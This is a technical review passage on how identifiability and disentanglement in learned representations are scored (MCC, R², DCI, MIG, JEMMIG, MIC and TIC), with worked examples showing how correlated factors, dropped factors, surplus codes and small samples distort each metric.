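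The type of identifiability a model needs depends on how its representation will be used. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes weak identifiability, meaning recovery up to a linear map, from strong identifiability, meaning recovery up to reordering, rescaling and an offset. The paper notes that weak identifiability may be enough for classification, since a classifier can adapt to rotated features. It is not enough for a causal discovery method that tests whether individual recovered noise variables are independent of the observations, because the independence holds for the true variables but not for rotated versions of them.

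In *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) chose a score to suit each theoretical result. They proved one result about recovering individual factors and another about approximately recovering the factors as a whole. They built a separate dataset for each result and used MCC for the individual factors and R² for the whole.

### High R² with low MCC on CausalVerse

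Large gaps between the two scores also occur in trained models. The study in which Li and colleagues varied the training task on CausalVerse used videos of a robot with 57 changing factors in one part and images of a ball on a slope with seven factors in the other. The video models build on TDRL, which trains the codes for each frame to follow a learned model of how they evolve from earlier frames. The image models build on iMSDA, which lets the distribution of some codes depend on the camera view. These methods supply the causal constraint, and the network is the same for every task within each part.

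| Training task | Video MCC | Video R² | Image MCC | Image R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Prototype-based learning | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Next-frame prediction | 0.24 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Reconstruction of internal features | 0.08 | 0.69 | – | – |
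| Denoising | – | – | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Prediction across views | – | – | 0.44 | 0.91 |

Among the leading models, the contrastive video model has the widest gap between MCC (0.36) and R² (0.92). Its codes jointly explain 92% of the factors' variance on average, but individual codes match individual factors poorly. If every matched pair had a correlation of exactly 0.36, a linear fit on the matched code would explain only 13% of a factor's variance.

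Several explanations are consistent with these two numbers. The codes may mix many factors, as in the worked example, or spread each factor over several codes. They may also transform individual factors nonlinearly, although this alone is an unlikely explanation because even cubing a normally distributed factor leaves a Pearson correlation of 0.77. If the factors are dependent, part of the R² could also come from the probe using factors that the codes contain to predict related ones that they omit. Li and colleagues don't specify the type of correlation or probe, so the R² of 0.92 doesn't establish that the mixing is linear.

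How low an MCC of 0.36 is depends on the number of factors. By a rough calculation, a random rotation of independent factors with equal variance would have an MCC of about 0.3 for 57 factors and between 0.5 and 0.6 for seven. The best video and image models score only slightly above these respective values. Most of the apparent advantage of images over video may therefore come from having fewer factors to match.

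A low MCC doesn't refute the theory behind a method, because a theorem applies only when its assumptions hold. In their own tests on CausalVerse, Chen and colleagues deliberately used data that did not meet every method's assumptions. They also note that their contrastive method aims to recover only blocks of factors. Across three image scenes, that method averaged an MCC of 0.43 and an R² of 0.97. A model trained on the true factor values averaged 0.99 on both scores, so the encoder could separate the factors.

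The two scores can also rank models differently. In another image experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the view-dependent constraint with one that makes each code affect few of the decoder's outputs. Compared with reconstruction, predicting a target shared by several views raised the MCC from 0.40 to 0.46 but lowered R² from 0.92 to 0.84.

R² values are harder to compare across papers than MCC values. For TDRL with its usual reconstruction task on the robot videos, Chen and colleagues reported an MCC of 0.24 and an R² of 0.64, while Li and colleagues reported an MCC of 0.25 and an R² of 0.82. Differences in training or in the probe could account for the gap in R², so papers that report R² need to describe the probe and the codes it could use.

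## Disentanglement scores

Disentanglement scores are meant to show whether single codes mix several factors or single factors are spread over several codes, which a high R² with a low MCC leaves unclear. Most start from a table with a row for each factor and a column for each code, whose entries measure how informative the code is about the factor. The scores differ in how the entries are calculated and how the table is summarised.

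### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi et al., 2020) reviews these scores and judges them by three properties. A representation has **modularity** if each code represents at most one factor, **compactness** if each factor is represented by as few codes as possible, and **explicitness** if a predictor can recover the factors from the codes.

If a model returns the pendulum angle twice and the light position once, its codes are modular but not compact. A single number that encodes both factors is compact but not modular. The earlier codes a + l and a − l are neither modular nor compact, but they are explicit because a linear predictor recovers both factors from them.

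Perfect modularity implies perfect compactness when there are as many codes as factors and the codes capture every factor. The reverse doesn't hold, because one code could capture two factors while another captures none.

Carbonneau and colleagues consider modularity more important in practice. One reason is that an angle that can go full circle is better encoded as two numbers than as one. A single number jumps from 2π to 0 while the object barely moves, whereas the angle's sine and cosine change smoothly. Modularity also matters more for editing. A user has to change two codes together to edit a factor that occupies both, but no other factor changes. If a code mixes factors, changing that code alone always changes more than one of them.

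Terminology varies between papers, so a score's formula is a safer guide to what it measures than its name. DCI, the best-known set of scores, uses "disentanglement" for modularity, "completeness" for compactness and "informativeness" for explicitness. *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) swaps disentanglement and completeness, describing disentanglement as the concentration of each factor in a single code. *L-VAE* (2025) describes explicitness as the ability to recover the input, which is reconstruction.

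All three properties are easiest to interpret when the factors are independent, as in the examples below. In Pendulum, the shadow quantities depend on the angle and the light, so even a correct shadow code carries information about both. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (Łazęcka and Szczurek, 2026) proves that when factors are correlated, forcing each code to correlate only with its own factor generally weakens its correlation with that factor.

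### DCI

Eastwood and Williams introduced DCI in 2018. To compute it, the evaluator trains a separate predictor for each factor from all the codes, then extracts importances Rᵢⱼ, which measure how much the prediction of factor i relies on code j.

**Disentanglement** uses the columns of the table. Dividing each code's importances by their sum gives shares pᵢⱼ that add up to 1 over the M factors. The score of code j is 1 minus the entropy of its shares:

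Dⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ pᵢⱼ log_M pᵢⱼ

The score Dⱼ is 1 if code j matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all factors. The overall score is the average of the Dⱼ, weighted by each code's share of total importance.

**Completeness** uses the rows. Dividing each factor's importances by their sum gives shares qᵢⱼ over the d codes, and the score of factor i is:

Cᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ qᵢⱼ log_d qᵢⱼ

**Informativeness** is the accuracy of the predictors.

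Here is an example with two factors and two codes.

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum angle | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Light position | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| **Disentanglement** | 0.53 | 0 | |

Code 1 scores 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1 − 0.137 − 0.332 = 0.53. Code 2 has two equal shares, so it scores 0. Both codes have a total importance of 1, so the overall disentanglement is 0.27. Because the overall score weights codes by total importance, codes with very little importance barely lower it. If code 2's importances were only 0.05 each, its weight would drop from 1/2 to 1/11 and the overall score would rise to 0.48.

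Papers average completeness differently. Carbonneau and colleagues use a plain average, which gives 0.20 here. *LatentVerse* (2026) gives more weight to factors that the codes capture better, and using total importance as the weight gives 0.15. The two averages are equal if each factor's importances sum to 1, as they do in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025).

The number of factors also affects the score. If the table included Pendulum's other two factors, with zero importance for both codes, code 1 would score 0.77 and code 2 would score 0.50, although neither code had changed. DCI can therefore distinguish a code that mixes two factors from one that mixes all four.

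Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, give two cases in which they consider the disentanglement score wrong. In the first, each of 11 codes has 0.8 of its importance on its own factor and 0.02 on each of the other ten. The score is only 0.60, although each code is mainly important for one factor. If the remaining 0.2 were all on one other factor, the score would be 0.79, so DCI penalises leakage more when it is spread across many factors. In the second case, code 1 has an importance of 1 for factor 1, while code 2 has importances of 0.01 and 0.09 for factors 1 and 2. Code 2 is mixed but gets a weight of only 1/11, so the overall score is 0.96, even though the codes may contain very little information about factor 2. Reporting informativeness for each factor would probably expose that problem.

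### How the predictor changes DCI

Evaluators usually use either lasso or a random forest as the predictor. Lasso is a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, and a code's importance is the size of its weight. A random forest combines many decision trees, and a code's importance reflects how much splitting on it improves the predictions.

Carbonneau and colleagues compared random forests and lasso on hand-constructed codes. When each of four factors had two identical codes, the random forest divided importance between the copies, and completeness was 0.7. Lasso kept one copy and discarded the other, so completeness was a perfect 1.0. Lasso also produced scores above 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness when the codes were pure noise, because its few nonzero weights looked like isolated links between codes and factors.

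They recommend the random forest, though it is slow and needs careful tuning. An overfitted forest makes informativeness look too high and disentanglement and completeness too low. Even with 10,000 samples, the scores typically differed from their values on 100,000 samples by about 0.03, so a smaller gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

Informativeness has no standard scale. Eastwood and Williams used the prediction error, for which lower is better, as Do and Tran (2019) note in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*. *Structural Equation-VAE* uses R². Carbonneau and colleagues use 1 − 6 × MSE, with factors scaled to run from 0 to 1 and negative results set to 0. On that scale, a predictor that always guesses the mean of a uniformly distributed factor has an MSE of 1/12 and scores 0.5, whereas its R² is 0.

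### MIG and JEMMIG

The mutual information gap (MIG) fills the table with mutual information instead of importances. The mutual information I(v; c) is the amount by which knowing a code c reduces the entropy H(v) of a factor v. For each factor, MIG takes the code with the most information, c\*, and the runner-up, c°:

MIG = (I(v; c\*) − I(v; c°)) / H(v)

The overall score is the average over factors. A related score, separated attribute predictability (SAP), uses the same kind of gap, but between the R² values of the two most predictive codes.

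Suppose the angle a and the light position l are independent and each takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so each has an entropy of 2 bits. If two codes both copy the angle, each carries 2 bits about it, and the angle's MIG is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. Neither code mixes factors, but the MIG is the same as if no code contained any information about the angle. Intermediate values are ambiguous too. The angle's MIG is 0.5 if one code carries all 2 bits and another carries 1 bit, and also if one code carries 1 bit and the others carry nothing.

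MIG can also be high when a single code mixes factors. The code 4a + l has 16 possible values, each of which determines both a and l. If the only other code is constant, both gaps are 2 bits and MIG is 1, its maximum.

Do and Tran designed the joint entropy minus mutual information gap (JEMMIG) to catch such codes. It starts from the joint entropy of the factor and its best code, which grows if the code contains anything besides the factor:

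JEMMIG = H(v, c\*) − I(v; c\*) + I(v; c°)

Lower scores are better. The score ranges from 0 to H(v) + log B, where B is the number of bins into which the evaluator divides the code's range. Carbonneau and colleagues divide the score by this maximum and subtract the result from 1, so their version runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

The table compares the scores on three sets of codes. It assumes 16 bins and a predictor that divides credit equally between copies.

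| Codes | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | MIG | JEMMIG (bits) | JEMMIG (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, l | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, a, l, l | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4a + l, constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |

JEMMIG detects a fault in both duplicated codes and a thoroughly mixed code, but gives them the same score. The two DCI scores identify which fault is present. JEMMIG's rescaled version also depends on the number of bins. With 100 bins instead of 16, both faulty sets would score 0.77.

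Binning affects every score that uses mutual information. Carbonneau and colleagues found that noise lowers these scores by pushing codes into neighbouring bins. Strongly curved relationships also lower them, because most samples fall into a few of the equal-width bins. MIG was 0 when the researchers encoded each angle as a sine and a cosine, and it gave the same score to two copies of a factor as to four.

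### MIC and TIC

Papers that follow CausalVAE mostly report the maximal information coefficient (MIC) and the total information coefficient (TIC). Both measure the dependence between two variables, here a factor and its matched code. To compute MIC, lay a grid over their scatter plot, calculate the mutual information between the row and column into which a point falls, and divide by the largest value that a grid of that size allows. MIC is the maximum over all permitted grids:

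MIC = max I(rows; columns) / log₂ min(number of rows, number of columns)

The result lies between 0 and 1. The limit on the number of cells is often n^0.6 for n data points, which is about 77 cells for 1,400 test images. Without a limit, a fine enough grid would give any data set a MIC of 1.

TIC uses the same calculations, but adds up the best results for each grid size instead of taking the largest. This sum can exceed 1, so CausalVAE papers, which report TIC as a percentage, presumably rescale it. In *Measuring dependence powerfully and equitably*, Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2015) introduced TIC to test whether two variables are related at all, and recommended MIC for ranking relationships by strength. Averaging TIC as a measure of quality goes beyond its intended purpose.

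In *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, Kinney and Atwal (2013) attribute MIC to Reshef and colleagues and argue against the score. Their paper is also older than TIC. Yang and colleagues nevertheless cite it for both scores, and *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models* (2024) incorrectly credits Kinney and Atwal with proposing MIC.

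One of their objections is that MIC can stay at 1 as noise increases. Suppose a code indicates whether the pendulum hangs to the left or right of vertical and is otherwise random. A two-by-two grid captures 1 bit, the maximum for a grid that size, so MIC is 1. Yet the best possible prediction of the angle from this code has an R² of only 0.75.

MIC and TIC also cover only part of the table. *Do-Operation Guided Causal Representation Learning with Reduced Supervision Strength* (Zhu, Xie and AbdAlmageed, 2022) reports that CausalVAE's evaluation averages the scores of matched pairs, so information about a factor in other codes doesn't affect the result. For models trained without labels, Zhu et al. match each factor to the code with the highest MIC, so one code can serve two factors. The mixed code 4a + l would then have a MIC of 1 for both.

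Evaluators can reduce this problem by computing the rest of the table. *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (2023) did so for a model with 100 codes and six labelled attributes of celebrity photographs. The 94 unmatched codes contained almost no information about the attributes.

MIC and TIC also do not measure whether the model has learned the right causal links. Zhu and colleagues trained CausalVAE models on Pendulum from correct and incorrect starting graphs, and the models could not add arrows missing from their starting graph. Both scores correlated only weakly with three measures of graph accuracy.

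Published values also vary widely. On Pendulum, Yang and colleagues reported MIC scores of 95.1 for CausalVAE and 93.8 for the conditional variational autoencoder, a difference of about one point. When Sadeghi and Abd Almageed ran both models, the scores were 74.1 and 43.3, a difference of about 31 points.

### What each score captures

The table below combines the examples above with the verdicts of Carbonneau and colleagues, who did not review MIC or TIC. The interventional robustness score (IRS), explained in a later section, measures how far codes move when factors other than their own change.

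| Score | Modularity | Compactness | Explicitness | Original scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | Yes | No | No | 0 to 1, higher is better |
| DCI completeness | No | Yes, with a random forest | No | 0 to 1, higher is better |
| DCI informativeness | No | No | Yes | Prediction error, lower is better |
| MIG | No | Yes | No | 0 to 1, higher is better |
| SAP | No | Yes | Yes | 0 to 1, higher is better |
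| JEMMIG | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 to H(v) + log B, lower is better |
| MIC on matched pairs | No | No | Partly | 0 to 1, higher is better |
| TIC on matched pairs | No | No | Partly | Sum over grid sizes, higher is better |
| IRS | Yes | No | Yes | 0 to 1, higher is better |

MIC and TIC are rated "partly" because they show that a code and a factor are related, but not how accurately a predictor could recover the factor.

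### Earlier studies of disagreement

Locatello and colleagues compared six scores on the 12,000 models from their 2018 study. Five of the scores ranked models similarly on dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes, but agreed only mildly on more realistic images. The sixth, a modularity score by Ridgeway and Mozer, was the exception. *GDLAM* (2026) still reports it alongside MIG and DCI. Carbonneau and colleagues found that it gives noise too high a score. The score divides by a code's largest mutual information with any factor, so when these values are all tiny, chance differences between them can make a random code look modular.

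Sepliarskaia and colleagues showed by construction how far the scores can diverge. In their example, each of two factors has a code of its own with ε bits of information about it, and a third code has ε₁ bits about each factor. Both factors have an entropy of 1 bit. Using mutual information as the importance, they derive:

DCI disentanglement = ε / (ε + ε₁)

MIG = |ε − ε₁|

If the shared code holds everything (ε = 0, ε₁ = 1), disentanglement is 0 and MIG is 1. If all the codes are nearly empty but the shared code is the emptiest (say ε = 0.01 and ε₁ = 0.0001), disentanglement is 0.99 and MIG is about 0.01. When ε and ε₁ are both 1, the formulas give a disentanglement of 0.5 and a MIG of 0, but the paper's table lists about 0 for disentanglement and 0.5 for MIG.

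However, the same researchers found strong rank correlations between the scores when they evaluated trained models on dSprites and Cars3D, a set of car images. The results from their constructed cases are therefore possible but not typical.

Carbonneau and colleagues found less agreement among the scores. They trained β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable penalty that encourages independent codes, in 36 configurations on Cars3D and on SmallNORB, a set of toy photographs. Rankings by different scores often correlated weakly or negatively, so the choice of score would have changed which model a researcher selected. One likely reason is that they varied the number of codes from 2 to 64, and a model with extra codes can become less compact while staying modular.

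Do and Tran compared JEMMIG with DCI on dSprites, using β-VAE and FactorVAE, which penalises dependence between codes more directly. Of the three DCI scores, only informativeness seemed to correlate with JEMMIG. Disentanglement and completeness often ranked ordinary variational autoencoders above some FactorVAE models, a ranking they considered wrong. But Do and Tran were promoting their own score, and they computed DCI with lasso, the predictor that later did badly on duplicated codes and noise.

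A more recent example fits the division between modularity and compactness. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compared models on 3DShapes, a set of simple rendered scenes, with three training runs each. DIP-VAE-II had the best DCI (0.867) and FactorVAE score (0.996), while β-VAE had the best MIG (0.169) and SAP (0.224). The FactorVAE score measures how well one can tell which factor was held fixed from which code varies least. This test is lenient. Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed three codes that each blended all three factors in similar proportions, and these codes received a perfect score of 1.

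### The recommended set of five

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed recommend reporting MIC, TIC, IRS, DCI and JEMMIG together, and describe all five as running from 0 to 1, with higher values better. The original definitions match this description for MIC and for two of the three DCI scores. TIC needs rescaling to fit it, and the third DCI score, informativeness, was originally defined as a prediction error, so lower values were better.

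JEMMIG is the most serious exception, because lower scores are better in its original version. Using it unchanged in a comparison where higher is better would rank the worst representations highest. *Physics-informed Variational Autoencoders for Improved Robustness to Environmental Factors of Variation* (2022) avoids this confusion by reporting the original and rescaled versions separately.

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed probably used the rescaled version on Pendulum, where their three models scored between 0.19 and 0.35. Scores that low on the original scale would mean nearly perfect codes, which would be hard to reconcile with a MIC of about 0.4 for two of the models.

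They also credit IRS with measuring all three properties. Carbonneau and colleagues find that it does not measure compactness, and *L-VAE* lists it only under modularity and explicitness. Their Pendulum comparison leaves out DCI, so the only score that covers compactness is JEMMIG, which combines it with the other two properties. The remaining scores produce different rankings. β-VAE comes first and CausalVAE last on IRS, while the order is reversed on MIC and TIC.

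Carbonneau and colleagues advise measuring each property separately and reporting results for each factor. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) largely follows the first part of this advice, using DCI for modularity, MIG for compactness and classifier accuracy for explicitness. DCI completeness with a random forest would be a more informative measure of compactness than MIG, because it gives partial credit to a factor spread over two codes and less to one spread over four.

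## When recovery and disentanglement scores mislead

An evaluator can test a metric by applying it to codes whose quality is already known. Sepliarskaia and colleagues required a metric to give disentangled codes a high score and entangled codes a low one, and concluded that the existing disentanglement metrics did not meet these requirements. Joshi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a score depends only on the encoder or also on unrelated conditions, such as correlation between the factors or the size of the test set.

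### Codes built by hand

In this study, the researchers drew factor values from a chosen distribution and computed the codes from them with a formula instead of training models, so they knew exactly how each code related to each factor. Most experiments used 1,000 samples, five factors and five random seeds. Wider sweeps covered 50 to 10,000 samples, 2 to 20 factors and 1 to 200 codes. The main metrics were MCC, R² and the disentanglement part of DCI.

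The factors were independent, correlated, or related by exact equations. An electrical circuit is an example of the last case, with four factors: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Resistance depends only on temperature, R = R₀(1 + αT), and voltage depends on current and resistance, V = IR. Temperature and current therefore determine the other two factors, so the circuit has an effective dimensionality of two. Pendulum also has an effective dimensionality of two, since the pendulum angle and light position determine both shadow quantities.

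| Requirement | Codes in the test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between factors should not affect the score | Perfect codes and linear mixtures | The same score at every correlation |
| Only the loss of information should lower the score | Perfect codes for some of the factors | 1 if the omitted factors follow from the others, less than 1 if not |
| Surplus codes should not affect the score | Copies, mixtures and codes that share a factor | The same score as with one code per factor |
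| Codes without information should score zero | Random numbers | About 0 |

No metric in the study met all four requirements.

### Correlated factors

Take the earlier three-factor example with a general mixing weight ε between 0 and 1:

c₁ = Z₁

c₂ = Z₂ + εZ₃

c₃ = εZ₂ + Z₃

Each factor has variance 1 and Z₁ is independent of the others, but Z₂ and Z₃ now have correlation ρ. The covariance of Z₂ with its code is 1 + ερ, and the variance of the code is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

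Corr(Z₂, Z₂ + εZ₃) = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

The correlation between Z₃ and c₃ is the same. Swapping the two codes would change the numerator to |ε + ρ|, which is never larger than 1 + ερ, so the best matching stays the same at every correlation:

MCC = (1/3) × (1 + 2(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ))

The table gives the result for ε = 0.5 and for ε = 1, where c₂ and c₃ both equal Z₂ + Z₃.

| Correlation ρ | MCC, ε = 0.5 | MCC, ε = 1 |
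|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| −0.5 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Each column uses the same encoder in every row. With ε = 0.5, editing c₂ changes Z₂ and Z₃ by amounts that do not depend on the correlation ρ, yet the MCC rises from 0.93 to 0.99 as ρ increases from 0 to 0.9. The codes in the last column are worse, because no decoder could recover Z₂ and Z₃ separately from their sum, but they still score 0.98 when the factors are strongly correlated.

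A similar calculation proves the earlier correction to Yao and colleagues, whose preprint and published paper both give such mixtures an MCC of 1. For a code aZ₂ + bZ₃ with correlation r to Z₂:

1 − r² = b²(1 − ρ²) / (a² + b² + 2abρ)

If b is not zero, the right-hand side is zero only when ρ is 1 or −1. The MCC therefore approaches 1 as the correlation becomes perfect but stays below 1 until then. Their practical warning still holds, since few readers would treat a score of 0.99 as evidence of mixing.

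The experiments showed the same pattern in mixtures of up to ten correlated factors. Both the Pearson and Spearman versions of MCC rose as the factors became more correlated, and the bias was larger with more factors.

R² avoids this bias, but only because it doesn't measure mixing. For ε = 0.5, a linear probe on all three codes scores 1 at every correlation, as it would for perfect codes. Limiting the probe to one code doesn't help much when the factors are correlated. As ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, the R² of a probe on c₂ alone rises from 0.8 to 0.98 for Z₂ and from 0.2 to 0.91 for Z₃. At ρ = 0.9, even a perfect code for Z₂ would score 0.81 on Z₃.

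Causal links produce the same difficulty. Suppose that Z₂ = aZ₁ + e, where the noise e is independent of Z₁, and that a code captures Z₁ and nothing else. Yao and colleagues show that the share of Z₂'s variance predictable from this code is:

R²(Z₂) = R²(Z₁) × a²Var(Z₁) / (a²Var(Z₁) + Var(e))

With a = 2 and both variances equal to 1, a perfect code for Z₁ has an R² of 0.8 for Z₂. The researchers also trained a model on simulated data with linear causal links, using a method that should make the code capture only Z₁. The code had an R² of 0.998 for Z₁, but also 0.75 and 0.80 for two other factors. When they deliberately mixed those two factors into the code, its R² for them fell to 0.54 and 0.66. An evaluator who treated a high R² for an unwanted factor as a sign of leakage would have judged the clean code leakier than the mixed one.

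DCI disentanglement separated perfect codes from mixtures more clearly than MCC did. Joshi and colleagues criticise it for falling close to zero at even moderate entanglement, which makes mixed codes hard to distinguish from useless ones. But those low scores may be right. They built each mixture from a random rotation, a stretch and a second random rotation, and measured entanglement by the condition number, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. Random rotations blend all the factors even without any stretch, so a mixture with a low condition number can still be thoroughly entangled.

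Some metrics make the opposite error to MCC and penalise perfect codes. With five or more factors, MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation between them rose to 0.99, although every code still matched its factor exactly. A perfect code for one factor also carries information about any factors correlated with it, which narrows the gap that MIG measures.

One precaution is to compare models only on data with the same correlations. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) does this in the related task of evaluating sparse autoencoders, which represent data with many codes, only a few of them active at a time. The true factors there are directions in space, and when those directions are similar, one learned direction can resemble several of them. The paper therefore compares methods within each correlation setting but not across settings. This makes a ranking fairer, but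 it can't show whether the best model has separated the factors.

### Dropped factors

A model may have fewer codes than there are factors. Whether this is a fault depends on which factors it omits. In the circuit, temperature and current are enough to work out resistance and voltage, but temperature and resistance give no information about the current.

MCC cannot distinguish these cases if it averages over matched pairs only, as it did in this study. A single perfect code for one of ten independent factors scored 1. The simplest remedy is to divide by the number of factors, which counts each unmatched factor as zero and would give the single code a score of 0.1. However, this would also penalise a model for omitting a redundant factor.

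R² does better because the probe has to predict every factor. When the factors were independent, R² was roughly the number of codes divided by the number of factors. When one factor was the cube of another, omitting the cubed factor still gave an R² near 1, as it should. But when one factor depended on two others jointly, omitting it lowered R² as if the model had lost information.

The probe, rather than R² itself, probably causes that last failure. Suppose that resistance and current vary independently, each with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in suitable units. Their product, the voltage, then has variance 9. A linear probe given both factors can explain 8/9 of that variance, while a probe that can multiply them can explain all of it.

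| Perfect codes kept | Information lost | MCC over matched pairs | Average R², linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, current | None | 1 | 0.97 |
| Temperature, resistance | Current and voltage | 1 | 0.61 |

Here even the linear probe ranks the two encoders correctly. But if both factors had a mean of zero, the product would be uncorrelated with each of them, and the same probe would explain none of its variance. Joshi and colleagues conclude that detecting such redundancy requires higher-order statistics, which consider several variables together. A sufficiently flexible probe with enough data already detects it. Their paper describes the R² probe as linear in one place and nonlinear in another, so it is unclear how flexible theirs was.

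The paper gives conflicting results for DCI disentanglement. A proof in the appendix shows that the score should stay at 1 when a model drops independent factors, because no code is important for predicting those factors and they don't count toward the average. In the detailed experiment, however, the score declines steadily as the model drops more factors. The experiment is the better guide to what an evaluator will see.

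The difference may arise because many random forest programs scale the importances for each factor to sum to 1, even if the forest can't predict that factor. Suppose three codes perfectly capture three of five factors, and the forest spreads the importance for the two missing factors evenly across the codes. Each code then has 60% of its importance on its own factor and 20% on each missing one, which gives a disentanglement score of 0.41. If the missing factors had zero importance, the score would be 1.

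DCI can also penalise a complete set of perfect codes when one factor determines another. If Z₂ = Z₁³, a nonlinear predictor can predict either factor from either code and may divide the importance between them. An even split would give a disentanglement score of 0.83 with five factors and 0.98 with 20. The measured drop also shrank with more factors, but collecting more samples didn't remove it.

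A linear predictor can avoid the dip. A better explanation for this than the paper's is that each code predicts its own factor exactly, so the other code adds nothing. The paper attributes it to a normal variable being uncorrelated with its own cube, but their correlation is 0.77.

### Surplus codes

All the main metrics distinguished entangled from disentangled codes with 20 factors and 40 codes. Problems appeared when the researchers used five factors and raised the number of codes further.

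| Type of surplus code | Example for two factors | Effect of adding codes |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled copies | 1.3Z₁, −0.7Z₂, 0.9Z₁, −1.5Z₂ | All the main metrics stay stable |
| One curved code per factor, plus blends | tanh Z₁, Z₂³, Z₁Z₂ | R² collapses |
| Linear mixtures | Four different weighted sums of Z₁ and Z₂ | DCI disentanglement rises from about 0.42 to 0.80 |
| Several codes sharing each factor | sin Z₁, cos Z₁, sin Z₂, cos Z₂ | MCC falls from about 0.85 to 0.65 |

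DCI disentanglement rose between 1.5 and 10 codes per factor, although every code was a mixture throughout. A larger set of random mixtures is more likely to include some that lie close to a single factor, and the predictor can rely on those. By a rough calculation for five independent factors and random mixing directions, the code closest to a given factor typically has a correlation of 0.7 with it if there are five codes and 0.9 if there are 50. The higher score therefore partly reflects a real property of the few codes the predictor uses. It is weak evidence about the other codes, and a user who edited one of those would still change several factors.

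MCC fell because it matches each factor with only one code. With 2 to 10 codes per factor, each code carried less information about its factor, even though the codes together still determined it. MCC can therefore be lower for a model that follows the advice of Carbonneau and colleagues to encode a full-circle angle as a sine and a cosine. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 in this test because each code still related to only one factor.

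The paper's summary figure, text and table disagree on how surplus codes affect R². In the detailed results, R² was stable when the surplus codes were rescaled copies and collapsed when they were nonlinear blends. Adding codes cannot remove information, so the collapse must come from the probe, which may overfit the extra inputs or fail to learn the nonlinear relationships. Carbonneau and colleagues gave a similar warning about the predictor. They judged predictor-based metrics the best family, provided that the evaluator sets them up carefully.

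### Random codes

A null encoder returns random numbers unrelated to the image, so it should score about zero on every metric. But one scored 0.83 on MCC when there were as many codes as factors and twice as many samples as codes.

Chance correlations explain why the score isn't zero. With n samples, the correlation between two unrelated variables has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Matching then searches for the strongest correlations, and the largest of m random values from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations from the mean, where log is the natural logarithm. With m codes, the expected score of a null encoder is therefore at least roughly:

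√(2 log m / n)

Joshi and colleagues call this a bound, but it relies on approximations that are loose for small m. It is also well below the measured scores. For the setting that scored 0.83, the paper lists a bound of 0.48, which corresponds to ten codes and 20 samples.

Even 0.48 is slightly too high for that case. With 20 samples, the strongest of ten chance correlations averages only about 0.4, and one-to-one matching can't raise that average. A score of 0.83 would be more typical of about four samples, so the correlations may come from a small held-out part of the data. That score is good evidence that noise can score highly on a tiny test set, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how high noise scores with a given number of samples.

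The paper advises against trusting MCC when the number of codes exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, but its own formula doesn't support a fixed ratio.

| Codes m | Samples n | m/n | √(2 log m / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

The first two rows have the same ratio, but the first has five times the chance score. The fifth row resembles a case the paper warns about, in which an evaluator scores the 4,096 internal values of a language model on a few hundred samples. Its ratio is 100 times the recommended limit, yet the formula gives a lower chance score than for five codes and 50 samples. The chance score depends far more on the number of samples than on the number of codes, because the formula uses only the logarithm of the number of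 codes. The last row has about as many samples as a Pendulum test set, where chance should add little to the score.

R² stayed close to zero for null encoders in all settings tested because the evaluators scored the probe on held-out data. DCI disentanglement rose moderately when samples were scarce. The version of MCC that uses the randomised dependence coefficient did worst, and its score for random codes did not fall to zero as the sample grew.

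Stable results can still contain this error. Ordinary MCC stabilized by about 100 samples in most settings, whereas R² and DCI needed about 500. With 50 samples and curved codes, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.35 for R² and less than 0.01 for MCC. An evaluator who looked only at the spread between runs would therefore prefer MCC on small samples, where chance inflates it most.

*Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) partly remedies this with an out-of-sample MCC, which chooses the matching on one part of the data and computes the correlations on the other. The search then no longer inflates the correlations of chance pairs, which average about 0.8/√n in absolute value for n samples in the second part. For 500 codes and 500 samples split in half, this gives 0.05, compared with about 0.16 when the evaluator matches and scores on all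 500. If the evaluator also uses the first part to fix the sign of each correlation, the expected score for random codes is zero.

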